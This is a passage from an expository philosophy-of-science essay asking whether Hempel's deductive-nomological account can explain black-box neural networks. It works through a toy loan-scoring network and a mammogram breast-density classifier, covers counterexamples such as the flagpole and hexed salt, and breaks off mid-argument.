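# Deductive-nomological and unificationist explanation of black-box algorithms

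## What there is to explain in a black-box algorithm

A black-box algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs in a way its users cannot inspect or cannot follow. Nearly all the algorithms now called black boxes come from machine learning, where programmers write a procedure that derives the rule for a task from examples, instead of writing the rule themselves. Hospitals use such models to sort X-rays and banks use them to score applicants, and the people affected often want to know why a model gave the answer it did. Whether they can have an explanation depends both on the models and on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have argued about the second question since the 1940s, and two of their theories, Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account and Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, set standards definite enough to apply to a trained model.

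### How a trained network computes

Most of the models in dispute are artificial neural networks. A network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units called nodes. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher 2020) describes how a node receives numbers from other nodes, computes their weighted sum, applies a non-linear function to that sum and sends on the result. Most nodes also add a constant, called the bias, before applying the non-linear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they determine what it computes.

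A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Suppose a bank decides on loans from three whole numbers: the applicant's income (0 to 10), the applicant's debt (0 to 10) and one digit of the applicant's postcode (0 to 9). The network has two nodes in its middle layer, h1 and h2, and one output, the score:

- h1 = max(0, income − debt)
- h2 = max(0, debt − 2)
- score = 2 × h1 − 3 × h2 − 1

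The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0 and otherwise refuses it. The two middle nodes each have three input weights and a bias, and the output has two weights and a bias, so the network has 11 parameters in all. The postcode digit has weight zero at both middle nodes, so it doesn't affect the score.

Applicant A has income 4, debt 3 and postcode digit 7. So h1 is 4 − 3 = 1 and h2 is 3 − 2 = 1. The score is therefore 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and the bank refuses the loan.

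The non-linear function here is max(0, …), which replaces any negative sum with zero. Without it, stacking layers would add nothing, because the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, 2 × income − 5 × debt + 5. An applicant with no income and no debt would then score 5 instead of −1.

The toy network's parameters are a stipulation. In a real network, training sets them. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the outline for supervised learning, the kind most relevant here. Engineers collect a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, which is a sample from some system in the world. They choose a network and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. An optimisation procedure, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, then changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. For a single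 weight w, one step is

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The engineers keep back part of the dataset as a test set, and a network that also does well on those unseen examples generalises.

Suppose the bank's records showed that applicant A had repaid a loan, so the score of −2 was too low. Adding 0.01 to the weight on h1 would raise A's score by 0.01. Adding the same amount to the postcode's weight at h1 would raise it by 0.14, because the digit is 7 and the output layer doubles any increase in h1. A step of gradient descent on A's record alone would therefore change that postcode weight fourteen times as much as the weight on h1. Over many applicants, such changes largely cancel out if postcodes are unrelated to repayment and add up if they are related. The arithmetic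 is the same for income, a respectable ground for a loan, as for postcode, a dubious one. The engineers choose the data, the layout and the procedure, but nobody chooses the finished parameters one by one, so there is no recorded reason for any of them.

### Three kinds of opacity

Nothing so far makes a network a black box, since every step of the toy network is open to inspection. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in classification systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, the observer's technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

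Secrecy is the simplest reason an algorithm can be a black box. Amazon's Nova models are a current example. They are closed models, available only through the company's own cloud service, AWS, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). A customer sends an input and gets an output back, but cannot see the parameters. A model of any size can be secret in this way, so the bank's model would also be a black box to applicant A if the bank kept its 11 numbers secret.

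Whether illiteracy makes a network opaque depends on the reader. Even with all 11 parameters printed out, the network is opaque to a reader who doesn't know what a weighted sum is, but not to one who does.

Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, illustrates opacity of scale. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters and run them, but nobody can follow them. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model processes. The files take up between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on the numerical precision, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. A person who read one parameter a second, without pause, would need about 35,000 years to read them all, and more than 1,700 years to read those active for a single token.

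Before neural networks became the usual example of opacity, Paul Humphreys called computer simulations epistemically opaque because they contain too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz (2022), who recall this definition in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that deep networks fit it both in training and in computing an output from an input.

A large network's calculation is hard to interpret as well as long. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists who know all the parameters still cannot easily match the nodes' activity to features that a person would recognise in the data. In the toy network, one can read h1 as the income left over after debt. The nodes of a large network come with no such reading, so someone with unlimited time could check every multiplication without learning what the numbers represent.

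Some secrecy remains even when a model's weights are published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can therefore inspect these trained models without being able to fully inspect what went into training them.

The philosophical question about explaining black boxes is chiefly about scale. A court order could make a company disclose its algorithm, and a course in mathematics could teach people the skills to read it, but neither would help anyone follow a trillion parameters.

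### The breast-density classifier

The dispute has a real example of its own, and an old one by the standards of the field. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer and can also hide tumours on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists grade density by eye in four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense) under a standard called BI-RADS. Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to do the grading. They used 41,479 mammograms for training, each with the grade that an experienced radiologist had originally given it, and 8,677 for testing. (Erasmus and colleagues print the second figure as 8,977, apparently a slip.)

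The team built the classifier on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network for images. The first 17 layers are convolutional, meaning they pass small grids of weights across the image, and the last combines the results. The network takes in the image as a set of numbers and outputs a short list of numbers, which the system uses to assign the image to the most probable category. It has the same basic structure as the loan network but is far larger.

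On the test set, the classifier matched the original radiologist's grade in 77% of cases across the four categories, and in 87% when the categories were merged into dense and non-dense. Massachusetts General Hospital then put the system into routine use, where agreement rose to 90% on four categories and 94% on two (10,149 of 10,763 mammograms).

The rise in agreement from the test set to the clinic does not show that the model improved. According to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, radiologists in the clinic saw the model's rating before accepting or rejecting it, which may well have drawn them towards it. In a separate experiment that avoided this problem, five radiologists graded 500 test mammograms without knowing the model's ratings. The team compared the model with their consensus using kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts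 chance matches and equals 1 when two sets of ratings always match. Kappa was 0.78, against 0.67 on the full test set and 0.85 in the clinic.

The percentages measure how often the model agreed with particular readers at a particular hospital, not how often it was right. In RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, a report from the radiological society that published the study, Lehman cautioned that the 6% of ratings that were rejected need not all be the machine's errors, because grading by eye is subjective and radiologists differ among themselves. An explanation of the classifier's accuracy, measured this way, may therefore have to mention the radiologists as well as the model.

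Erasmus and colleagues introduced the classifier to philosophy as their worked example. They argued that even very complex medical networks can be explained in the traditional senses, including Hempel's, but that complexity makes the explanations harder to understand. Their argument would be the same for a newer and larger model, so the example's age does not weaken it.

### Four things one might want explained

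In philosophy, the explanandum is the statement of what is to be explained, and the explanans is the set of statements that explain it. In Räz's stock example, the explanandum is that the window shattered and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. People who talk about "explaining AI" often leave the explanandum vague, and those who seem to disagree about whether a model has an explanation may have different explananda in mind. Räz sorts explananda by the part of machine learning they concern. Four are worth distinguishing for the loan network and the classifier.

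One thing to explain is a single output, such as why applicant A scored −2 or why the classifier put this mammogram in the dense category. Applicant A may want the whole computation, or may only want to know what would have led to a different result (with a debt of 2 instead of 3, the score would have been 3). Räz treats both requests as legitimate but warns against assuming that every request for an explanation involves a contrast of the second kind, because someone who asks only what would flip a decision takes the model for granted, and the choice of model may itself need defending.

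A model's general behaviour is another explanandum. One can ask why the loan network approves 350 of the 1,210 possible applicants and none whose debt is 5 or more. This question is about the function as a whole and cannot be answered from any single applicant's case. The classifier's 77% agreement is also general behaviour, but it is a statistical fact about both the function and a particular set of mammograms. The same network might have a different figure on images from another hospital.

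One can also ask why training produces models that behave this way. Many networks have a great many parameters relative to their number of training examples. They often do well on both those examples and new ones, although one would expect such networks to fit the training examples closely and fail on new ones. Räz reports several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer to why deep networks generalise. He describes a similar gap in explaining optimisation, where gradient descent tends to find good parameter settings even though it uses only the local slope of the loss and could get stuck at poor ones.

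The same explanandum can have more than one explanans. For example, a person can explain a single output by the parameters alone, or by the parameters together with the training that set them. Opacity limits the choice. To explain an output of a Nova model, someone outside the company that makes it can only give it more inputs and observe the outputs. With an open-weight model, the parameters are available as premises, but the training data may not be.

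The last thing to explain is the phenomenon the model predicts, such as why some breasts are dense or why some borrowers default. This is easily confused with the model's general behaviour, because an accurate model seems to have captured something true. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that we cannot move from explaining the model's behaviour to explaining the phenomenon, even in the ideal case. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a test of faithfulness compares an explanation of the model with the model itself. Neither examines whether the model reaches its results by the same process that produces the phenomenon. Suppose the loan network predicted defaults perfectly. A faithful account of it would cite income, debt and the weights, but would leave open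 whether debt causes people to default or whether something else, such as illness, causes both.

Emily Sullivan, as Beisbart and Räz report her view, draws the line less firmly. She holds that scientists can learn about melanoma from a network that identifies it, even if they know little about how the network works, provided there is enough evidence connecting the model with the disease. But that evidence has to come from outside the model, as Oh and Jin also require, though they allow that a model may suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Explaining tumours or defaults is therefore a further task that needs its own premises. The sections below cover single outputs, general behaviour and the results of training, and discuss the world beyond the model only where a source does.

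## The deductive-nomological account and what it demands

Early positivists denied that science explains anything. According to Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, they associated explanation with idealist metaphysics, and physicists such as Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem later judged theories by how well they described the facts rather than how much they explained. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, defined explanation without metaphysics. On their view, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts.

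### The schema and its four conditions

Their opening example is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube. It rises because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Some of the statements in this account describe particular conditions, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise. The general form is:

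- C1, C2, …, Ck (statements of particular conditions)
- L1, L2, …, Ln (general laws)
- Therefore E (the explanandum)

The conditions and laws together make up the explanans. Hempel later named such arguments deductive-nomological, or DN, where "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain at least one general law that is required for the deduction. The explanans must have empirical content, meaning that observation or experiment could in principle test it. Every statement in the explanans must be true.

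The account requires a law that the deduction needs, which rules out some valid arguments. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), gives the example "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore the soap bubbles first expanded." The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't explain why the bubbles expanded. Adding a law of physics to the premises wouldn't help, because the argument would still be valid without it. The account doesn't require premises about particular conditions. Astronomers can explain how double stars move in general by deducing it from the laws of celestial mechanics alone.

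A valid explanation of something observable must have empirical content, since premises that entail something observable can be tested. Hempel and Oppenheim list empirical content separately because some well-known explanations lacked it. Their target was the biologists who explained life by a "vital force". Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physicists have indirect tests for them and laws about their strength, while the vitalists had neither for their force.

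An alternative to the truth condition is to require only that the evidence strongly support the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected this because an account that fitted the evidence of its day would then have been a correct explanation until contrary evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that the account had only seemed correct. Hempel used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that meets the other conditions but may have false premises. For example, the phlogiston theory gave only potential explanations of combustion, because its premises were false.

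### Why a deduction should explain anything

Hempel's answer begins with an observation that the philosopher John Dewey made while washing up. Dewey took some glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then shrank back inside. Each tumbler had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film outwards. The bubbles shrank back as the glass and the air cooled. Hempel wrote that, given these facts and the gas laws, the behaviour of the bubbles "was to be expected", and in this sense the argument lets us understand why it happened. The laws make the facts relevant, because without them the warming of the air would just be something that happened before the bubbles grew.

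"Expected" here describes a logical relation between premises and conclusion, not a feeling. Hempel and Oppenheim insisted that an explanation need not reduce the strange to the familiar. For example, the law of gravitation explains why things fall, though falling is far more familiar than the law. On this view, applicant A might find the loan network's parameters baffling and still have a complete explanation.

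Few explanations outside textbooks state all their premises. Someone may say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed, but this remark contains no law and too few conditions to predict the accident. Sometimes the speaker leaves out only what is obvious, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. In other cases nobody could supply the missing premises. Hempel and Oppenheim mention critics who trace the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis. Such an account may point to a real correlation and suggest where to look for laws, but it falls well short of a deduction.

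Hempel called an outline of this sort, which indicates the relevant laws and conditions without fully stating them, an explanation sketch. A letter telling applicant A that their debt is too high for their income is one example. A bank that has the network's parameters could use them to fill in the sketch, but a bank that rents a closed model from another company could send the same letter without being able to fill it in.

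### What counts as a law

Since every DN explanation needs a law, the account is only as clear as the notion of a law. Hempel and Oppenheim borrowed a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and called a sentence lawlike if it has every feature of a law except possibly truth. They then tried to list these features.

Universal form is not enough to make a true statement a law. "All metals conduct electricity" is universal, but so is "Every apple in this basket now is red". Even if the second sentence is true, it can't explain why any particular apple in the basket is red. It covers a limited number of cases and mentions a particular object, but neither feature alone disqualifies a statement as a law. Kepler's laws cover a finite set of planets, and a true general statement about free fall on the moon mentions the moon.

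Hempel and Oppenheim dealt with this by distinguishing fundamental laws from derivative ones. A fundamental law is a true universal statement that makes no essential mention of any particular object. A derivative law may mention a particular object if it follows from fundamental laws. The statement about free fall on the moon counts as a derivative law because it follows from more general laws of mechanics, but the statement about the basket doesn't follow from any such law.

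They pointed out a loophole themselves. Let "ferple" mean "either an apple in this basket now or a sample of ferric oxide". Then "Everything ferple is red" mentions no particular object, at least on the surface, and has no fixed limit to its scope. To exclude it, they required that the terms in a fundamental law be purely qualitative, so that one can state their meaning without referring to any particular thing. "Soft" and "liquid" qualify, but "lunar" and "medieval" do not. They conceded having no precise definition of "purely qualitative". Salmon recounts in *The First Decade (1948-57)* that Goodman went further and argued that whether a term counts as qualitative depends on which vocabulary one starts from.

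By 1965 Hempel was using another test from Goodman, which asks whether a statement supports claims about cases that have not occurred. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in this cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it. By contrast, "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if true, gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined the board. It also can't explain why Harry Smith, who is on the board, is bald. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* quotes a passage in which Hempel also excludes any statement equivalent to a finite list of statements about single cases, so a law has to do more than summarise data.

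These criteria exclude most of the bad cases, but Salmon shows their limits with two sentences. "No gold sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kg" and "No enriched uranium sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kg" are both presumably true, and they have the same form, unlimited scope and sort of vocabulary. Yet the uranium sentence is lawful, since the critical mass of enriched uranium is far below that figure, while the gold sentence just happens to be true. The counterfactual test separates them correctly, because if someone brought together two gold hemispheres of 60,000 kg each, nothing in physics would stop them from forming a sphere. But we know this only because we already know which statements about gold and uranium are laws, so the test can't serve as a definition, as Hempel admitted. His requirements for a law are therefore best taken as a set of marks (general form, no essential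 mention of particular objects, support for counterfactuals) that usually go together.

### The refusal of applicant A as a deduction

Here is applicant A's case in DN form:

- C1: Applicant A has an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a postcode digit of 7.
- C2: The bank ran A's application through its loan network.
- L1: For every application that the bank runs through the network, score = 2 × max(0, income − debt) − 3 × max(0, debt − 2) − 1. **(This premise would have to be the law.)**
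- L2: The bank refuses every application whose score is not above 0.
- Therefore E: the bank refused A's application.

C1, C2 and L1 entail a score of −2, and a refusal follows from that score and L2. The deduction is valid, and its premises are true by stipulation. The premises have empirical content, because anyone with access to the system can submit applications and compare the scores with the formula.

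L2 is general too, but it states a policy that the bank could change tomorrow. If we take A's score as the explanandum instead of the refusal, we no longer need L2, and L1 is the only general premise left. So whether the argument is a DN explanation depends on whether L1 is a law. L1 has universal form and supports counterfactuals, such as what A would have scored with a smaller debt. But it refers to one bank's network, so it could be a derivative law at best, and it isn't obvious which fundamental laws it would follow from.

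Only someone who has the formula can deduce A's score. Hempel and Oppenheim made a similar point about "emergent" properties, such as the transparency of water, which some philosophers had thought impossible in principle to explain from the parts. They argued that a property is unexplainable only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the thing into parts, and a choice of which facts about the parts to use. A's score is unexplainable relative to the three inputs alone, but can be deduced in two lines of arithmetic once the parameters are included.

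We can also derive general behaviour from the same formula, such as the fact that the bank approves nobody whose debt is 5 or more. Incomes stop at 10, so for a debt of d the first node's output is at most 10 − d. For any d of 5 or more, the score is therefore at most 2 × (10 − d) − 3 × (d − 2) − 1 = 25 − 5d. This is 0 when d is 5 and negative when d is larger, so the score is never above 0. The derivation resembles the way physicists explain Galileo's law of falling bodies by deducing it from Newton's laws.

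Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account is incomplete because its formal definition covers only the explanation of particular events. In a footnote, they admitted that explaining laws raised a problem they could not solve. One can join Kepler's laws to Boyle's law about gases to make a single stronger statement, and then deduce Kepler's laws from it. The deduction is valid and its premise is true and lawful, but it amounts to explaining Kepler's laws by themselves. Deducing Kepler's laws from Newton's is a real explanation because Newton's laws are more comprehensive, but Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion for "more comprehensive".

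The same difficulty arises for the loan network. "The bank approves nobody whose debt is 5 or more, and Boyle's law holds" entails the bank's behaviour, as L1 does. We are right to prefer the derivation from L1, but the four conditions don't justify that preference. Páez thinks the situation is no better today than in 1948.

### The flagpole and the debt

One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of optics and geometry, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is as tall as it is. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, write out both arguments in DN form. Both are valid, use the same laws and may have true premises, so the four conditions don't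 account for the direction of explanation.

The loan network gives the same result. Suppose we know that A's income is 4 and A's score is −2. At that income, debts of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 7, 5 and 3, a debt of 3 gives −2, and every larger debt gives −7 or less. So A's debt must be 3. If L1 counted as a law when we derived the score, it counts as one here too. But A has a debt of 3 because of what A borrowed and repaid, not because of the score.

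A defender of the account can appeal to the word "antecedent" to exclude the backward argument, but this helps only under some wordings of the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim required the particular conditions to hold before the explanandum event or at the same time. A ran up the debt before the network produced the score, so perhaps the score is not an admissible condition. But we can reword the explanandum as the fact that A has a debt of 3 at the moment when the score appears. The two facts are then simultaneous, as the height of the pole and the length of its shadow are for all practical purposes, and the backward argument is admissible again.

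The four conditions can also be read as necessary but not sufficient, which is how Hempel and Oppenheim introduce them. On that reading, the flagpole shows that an explanation needs something more, but it does not count against requiring laws and truth. This is a fair defense of the conditions, but it helps the account as a whole less, because the later, formal part of the same paper offers a full definition of explanation for particular events, and Salmon notes that this definition includes no causal requirement.

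The obvious extra requirement is causation, since the pole causes the shadow and the debt causes the score. Causal theories of explanation add this requirement, but Hempel could not. He and Oppenheim had casually equated DN explanation with causal explanation in 1948, but by 1965, as Salmon reports, Hempel explicitly denied that causality plays any essential part in explanation. Someone who follows him must either accept the backward derivations as explanations or find a non-causal reason to exclude them. Accepting them is hard in the bank's case, where it means telling applicant A that the refusal explains the debt. Kitcher tried to exclude them by arguing that they belong to a less unifying pattern of argument.

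### Hexed salt and the postcode

In another standard counterexample, which goes back to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a magician casts a "dissolving spell" over some table salt. Someone then puts the salt in water and it dissolves. One can then argue that all hexed salt dissolves in water, this salt was hexed, and so it dissolved. The generalisation is true, it supports counterfactuals as well as any statement about salt does, and the deduction needs it. But the argument includes the spell in the explanation even though the spell had no effect.

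The postcode digit can be irrelevant in the same way as the spell. It is true that the bank refuses everyone with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a postcode digit of 7, and this generalisation, together with C1 and C2, entails that the bank refused A. But the digit made no difference to the decision. Including it can mislead applicants about something that matters to them, because it gives them good reason to suspect that the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

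Hempel requires the premises to include a law that the deduction needs. This requirement doesn't block the argument, because it applies to whole premises. If we delete the generalisation about income, debt and postcode, nothing remains to connect A's circumstances with the refusal.

The natural repair is to apply the deletion test inside the generalisation. We remove any condition whose removal leaves the generalisation true, and accept the argument only when no more can be removed. "All hexed salt dissolves" becomes "All salt dissolves". In the bank's case the test removes the postcode but keeps income and debt, because an applicant with the same income and no debt scores 7 and one with the same debt and an income of 6 scores 2. Sometimes the test gives more than one answer. The bank refuses everyone with an income of 0 and everyone with a debt of 6, so an applicant with both has two trimmed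 explanations, which seems harmless because either fact would have been enough for a refusal.

The repair is hard to apply in practice when the model is opaque. The toy network's parameters show at once that the postcode has no effect on the output, but someone who can't see them has to try the other nine digits. Nobody could try every alternative value for every pixel in a mammogram.

The formal definition of 1948 also allowed irrelevant explanations for a purely logical reason. The law that all metals conduct heat entails that if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat. We can then add a particular condition: "If it is the case that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, then Mount Everest is snowcapped." This condition is true, because in standard logic a conditional with a true consequent is true. The condition alone doesn't entail that Mount Everest is snowcapped, but together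 with the law it does. The definition would therefore count a law about metals as explaining the snow on Everest, and the same construction would make that law explain the refusal of applicant A.

Hempel and Oppenheim anticipated this problem and added a clause requiring that, given the law, there be a way to establish the particular condition without also establishing the explanandum. Thirteen years later Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a cleverer construction that the clause did not rule out. Salmon illustrates it with a derivation that begins from the diminishing marginal utility of money and ends with the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kaplan and Jaegwon Kim each proposed a further fix, and Salmon treats the problem as a technical defect with a technical cure. The hexed salt example is a more serious problem because its premises contain no logical trick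 that such a fix could rule out.

### Explanation and prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that if explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, then the same argument could have predicted it. In an explanation, we already know that E is true and supply the laws and conditions afterwards, whereas in a prediction we start with the laws and conditions and derive E before the event. They regarded this difference as pragmatic. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, repeated that deductive explanation and deductive prediction have the same structure, and he later extended the idea to statistical explanation.

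One of the thesis's two claims is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel still defended this claim in 1965, when he distinguished two uses of "why". Some why-questions ask for an explanation of a fact, and others ask for reasons to believe a claim, as when someone responds to a hurricane forecast with "Why should that be so?" In Hempel's view, any adequate answer to an explanatory question also gives a reason to believe that the event occurs.

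The converse claim, that every adequate deductive prediction could serve as an explanation, is much harder to defend, and Hempel came to regard it as open to question. The backward flagpole argument can predict what a tape measure will show, but it doesn't explain the height. A falling barometer has long been the stock example. Sailors use it to predict storms, but no one thinks it explains them.

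Accurate machine-learning models might seem to refute the thesis that prediction and explanation have the same structure. The editorial by Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022) introduces a special issue of *Minds and Machines* on machine learning, with the question "Prediction Without Explanation?" in its title. The argument would be that if the thesis were true, whatever predicts well should also explain, but deep networks predict very well and even their builders often cannot say why a predicted event occurs.

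The argument fails because it uses "prediction" in a different sense from Hempel and Oppenheim's. Their thesis concerns arguments that can be used either to explain or to predict. When the breast-density classifier assigns a mammogram to the dense category, its output is at most the conclusion of such an argument, without the law or statement of conditions needed to deduce that the breast is dense. The output is therefore no more a counterexample to their thesis than a correct guess would be.

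Deducing a radiologist's grade from the classifier's output would require a false general premise, that a radiologist who hasn't seen the classifier's rating always agrees with it. Given that premise and the condition that the classifier rated this mammogram as dense, it would follow that such a radiologist will grade the breast as dense. But the classifier and the original radiologists disagreed about many of the test mammograms. The generalisation is at best statistical, which calls for a different kind of argument.

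If the agreement between classifier and radiologist were perfect and not accidental, the argument would be a good deductive prediction of the radiologist's grade. It would still not explain the grade, because the radiologist looked at the tissue and not at the classifier. This is a counterexample to the converse claim, that predictions could have served as explanations. However, it does not depend on the classifier's opacity, since a barometer is not opaque and raises the same problem. The claim that explanations could have served as predictions is unaffected, because only an explanation with no predictive power would refute it.

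Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body, and could calculate the entire future from them. Its predictions would be DN arguments. A learning system that matched those predictions by picking up correlations in data would reach the same conclusions without the laws. In *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) argues that enthusiasts for a machine-learning science of society mistake success at finding regularities for the deterministic prediction Laplace had in mind.

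Opaque predictors weaken Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 claim that explanation is important because of its predictive force. They reasoned that people learn to anticipate and control events through the generalisations that explain them. But a hospital with an accurate classifier can anticipate what a radiologist will say without any such generalisation. If foresight were the only reason to want explanations, good black boxes would make them less valuable.

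By contrast, someone who accepts L1 and knows A's income and debt can predict the network's own output, deducing the score of −2 before the bank runs the application. If L1 is a law, the same deduction can explain the score afterwards, as the symmetry thesis holds. If L1 is only a true generalisation about one bank's software, the deduction predicts the score without explaining it. Similarly, someone who knows that all the apples in the basket are red can safely predict the colour of the next apple out, but not explain it.

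## Can a trained network serve as a law?

The deduction of applicant A's score is a DN explanation only if L1, the formula that gives the loan network's score for every application, is a law. Erasmus and colleagues use the same kind of premise to explain every grade the breast-density classifier assigns, so those explanations also depend on whether such a formula is a law.

### Deducing a mammogram's grade

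Their recipe is to list the classifier's architecture, the weights at every node, the connections between nodes, and the numbers that make up the image. Anyone who then carries out the arithmetic gets the classifier's output numbers, and a rule that assigns each image to its most probable category gives the grade. In the form used for applicant A:

- C3: Image I consists of these pixel values (a long list).
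- C4: The hospital ran I through the classifier.
- L3: For every image, the classifier's output numbers are the result of this calculation (the architecture and all the parameters, roughly 11 million in a standard ResNet-18).
- L4: The system assigns every image to the category with the highest output number.
- Therefore E: the system assigned I to the dense category.

Erasmus and colleagues call this an explanation sketch, in Hempel's sense, and a hospital that holds the parameter file could complete it. L4 is a convention, like the bank's rule about scores above 0, because the designers could have set the system to flag every image with more than a 30% probability of being dense. So the explanation depends mainly on L3.

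### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. They therefore reject the view, held by many people in machine learning, that a network becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex and more accurate. They concede that added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand, but they treat understanding as a separate matter.

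One argument for DN explanations starts from a law L and a set of facts F that together entail an explanandum x. It then replaces L with many laws, M1 to Mn, that jointly entail L.

- M1 to Mn entail L, and L and F entail x. So M1 to Mn and F entail x, and the new argument is valid.
- Each of the new premises is a law, and putting it in a longer list does not make it less lawlike.
- The new laws agree with our best theories and evidence, so the longer explanans is as acceptable as the shorter one.
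- The new argument is therefore a DN explanation of x, however large n is.

Their example is a steel bearing that moves across a table when someone brings a magnet near. The simple law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals explains the movement. A physicist could replace it with laws of motion and laws about the force that a field induces in metal, and add facts about friction and the magnet's initial distance. This explanation is harder to understand, but the bearing's movement still follows from laws and conditions.

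They also hold that adding irrelevant remarks about hexing to a good explanation of why some salt dissolved makes the explanation worse but does not destroy it. Replacing "all salt dissolves" with "all and only hexed salt dissolves" does destroy it, because the new premise is false. They say that a network's complexity is not irrelevant in the way that hexing is. That is true of the network as a whole, but not of every parameter in every case. In the loan network, h2 is 0 for anyone with a debt of 2 or less, so the weight of −3 on h2 does not affect their score.

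The step about validity is correct, since adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. But a DN explanation must also contain a law that the deduction needs, and an extra premise can remove that need. If we add "A's score was −2" to the explanation of that score, the conclusion follows without L1. Erasmus and colleagues' sketch of the classifier has this flaw as worded, because it includes the output value c among the particular facts. If c is the category, the explanandum is already a premise. If c is the list of output numbers, the grade follows from c and L4 without the parameters. Deducing c instead of using it as a premise, as in the version above, fixes the flaw. The thesis then holds for additions that leave the law necessary to the deduction.

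The thesis is also conditional. If an argument is already a DN explanation, it remains one however many premises it has. The thesis can't turn an argument without a law into an explanation, so it doesn't settle whether L1 or L3 is a law.

Páez replies that calling opaque models explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever physically or computationally produced the output, since something must have. If it means a true text describing how the output came about, Páez considers the claim false, because people cannot always supply one. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading as irrelevant to what people want when they ask for explainable AI. Both sides therefore use "explanation" to mean a text, and they disagree about whether a text like the one above can satisfy Hempel's conditions.

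### Lists and generalisations

Páez considers what things a law about a network might relate to each other. He rejects laws that connect classes of inputs with outputs, because no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time. Correctness doesn't matter here, since the deduction about applicant A explains why the bank refused, whether or not A would have repaid. But he ends his survey with the parameters of the finished model, which is where Erasmus and colleagues begin.

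Páez's main objection to using the parameters as a law is that they are only a list, and Hempel excluded finite lists of statements about single cases. Eleven statements like "The weight from income to h1 is 1" form such a list. Páez adds that a trained model is an artefact custom-made for one purpose, that its parameters reflect one dataset, and that its features often correspond to nothing outside that setting. He allows that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably does use features that correspond to natural kinds.

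However, the list of parameters describes only 11 stored numbers, whereas L1 gives the score of every application, including those nobody has made. For example, someone with an income of 9 and a debt of 1 would have h1 = 8 and h2 = 0, and so would score 15. A summary of the bank's past decisions, the kind of statement Hempel meant to exclude, would not support that claim.

There are only 1,210 possible applications, so L1 is equivalent to 1,210 shorter statements, but each of those is also general. For example, "Every application with income 4, debt 3 and postcode digit 7 scores −2" applies to any number of people, including people not yet born.

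Páez himself comes close to conceding the point earlier in the same chapter, when he calls machine-learning models "akin to a law of nature" because they admit infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. He is arguing there that theories built to explain single events can't explain a whole model. But if a model is general enough to resemble a law when we want to explain it, it is hard to see why it would be less general when we use it to explain something else.

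The objection does leave one difficulty, which is that L1 refers to a particular bank's network. We can remove the reference by moving the parameters into the conditions:

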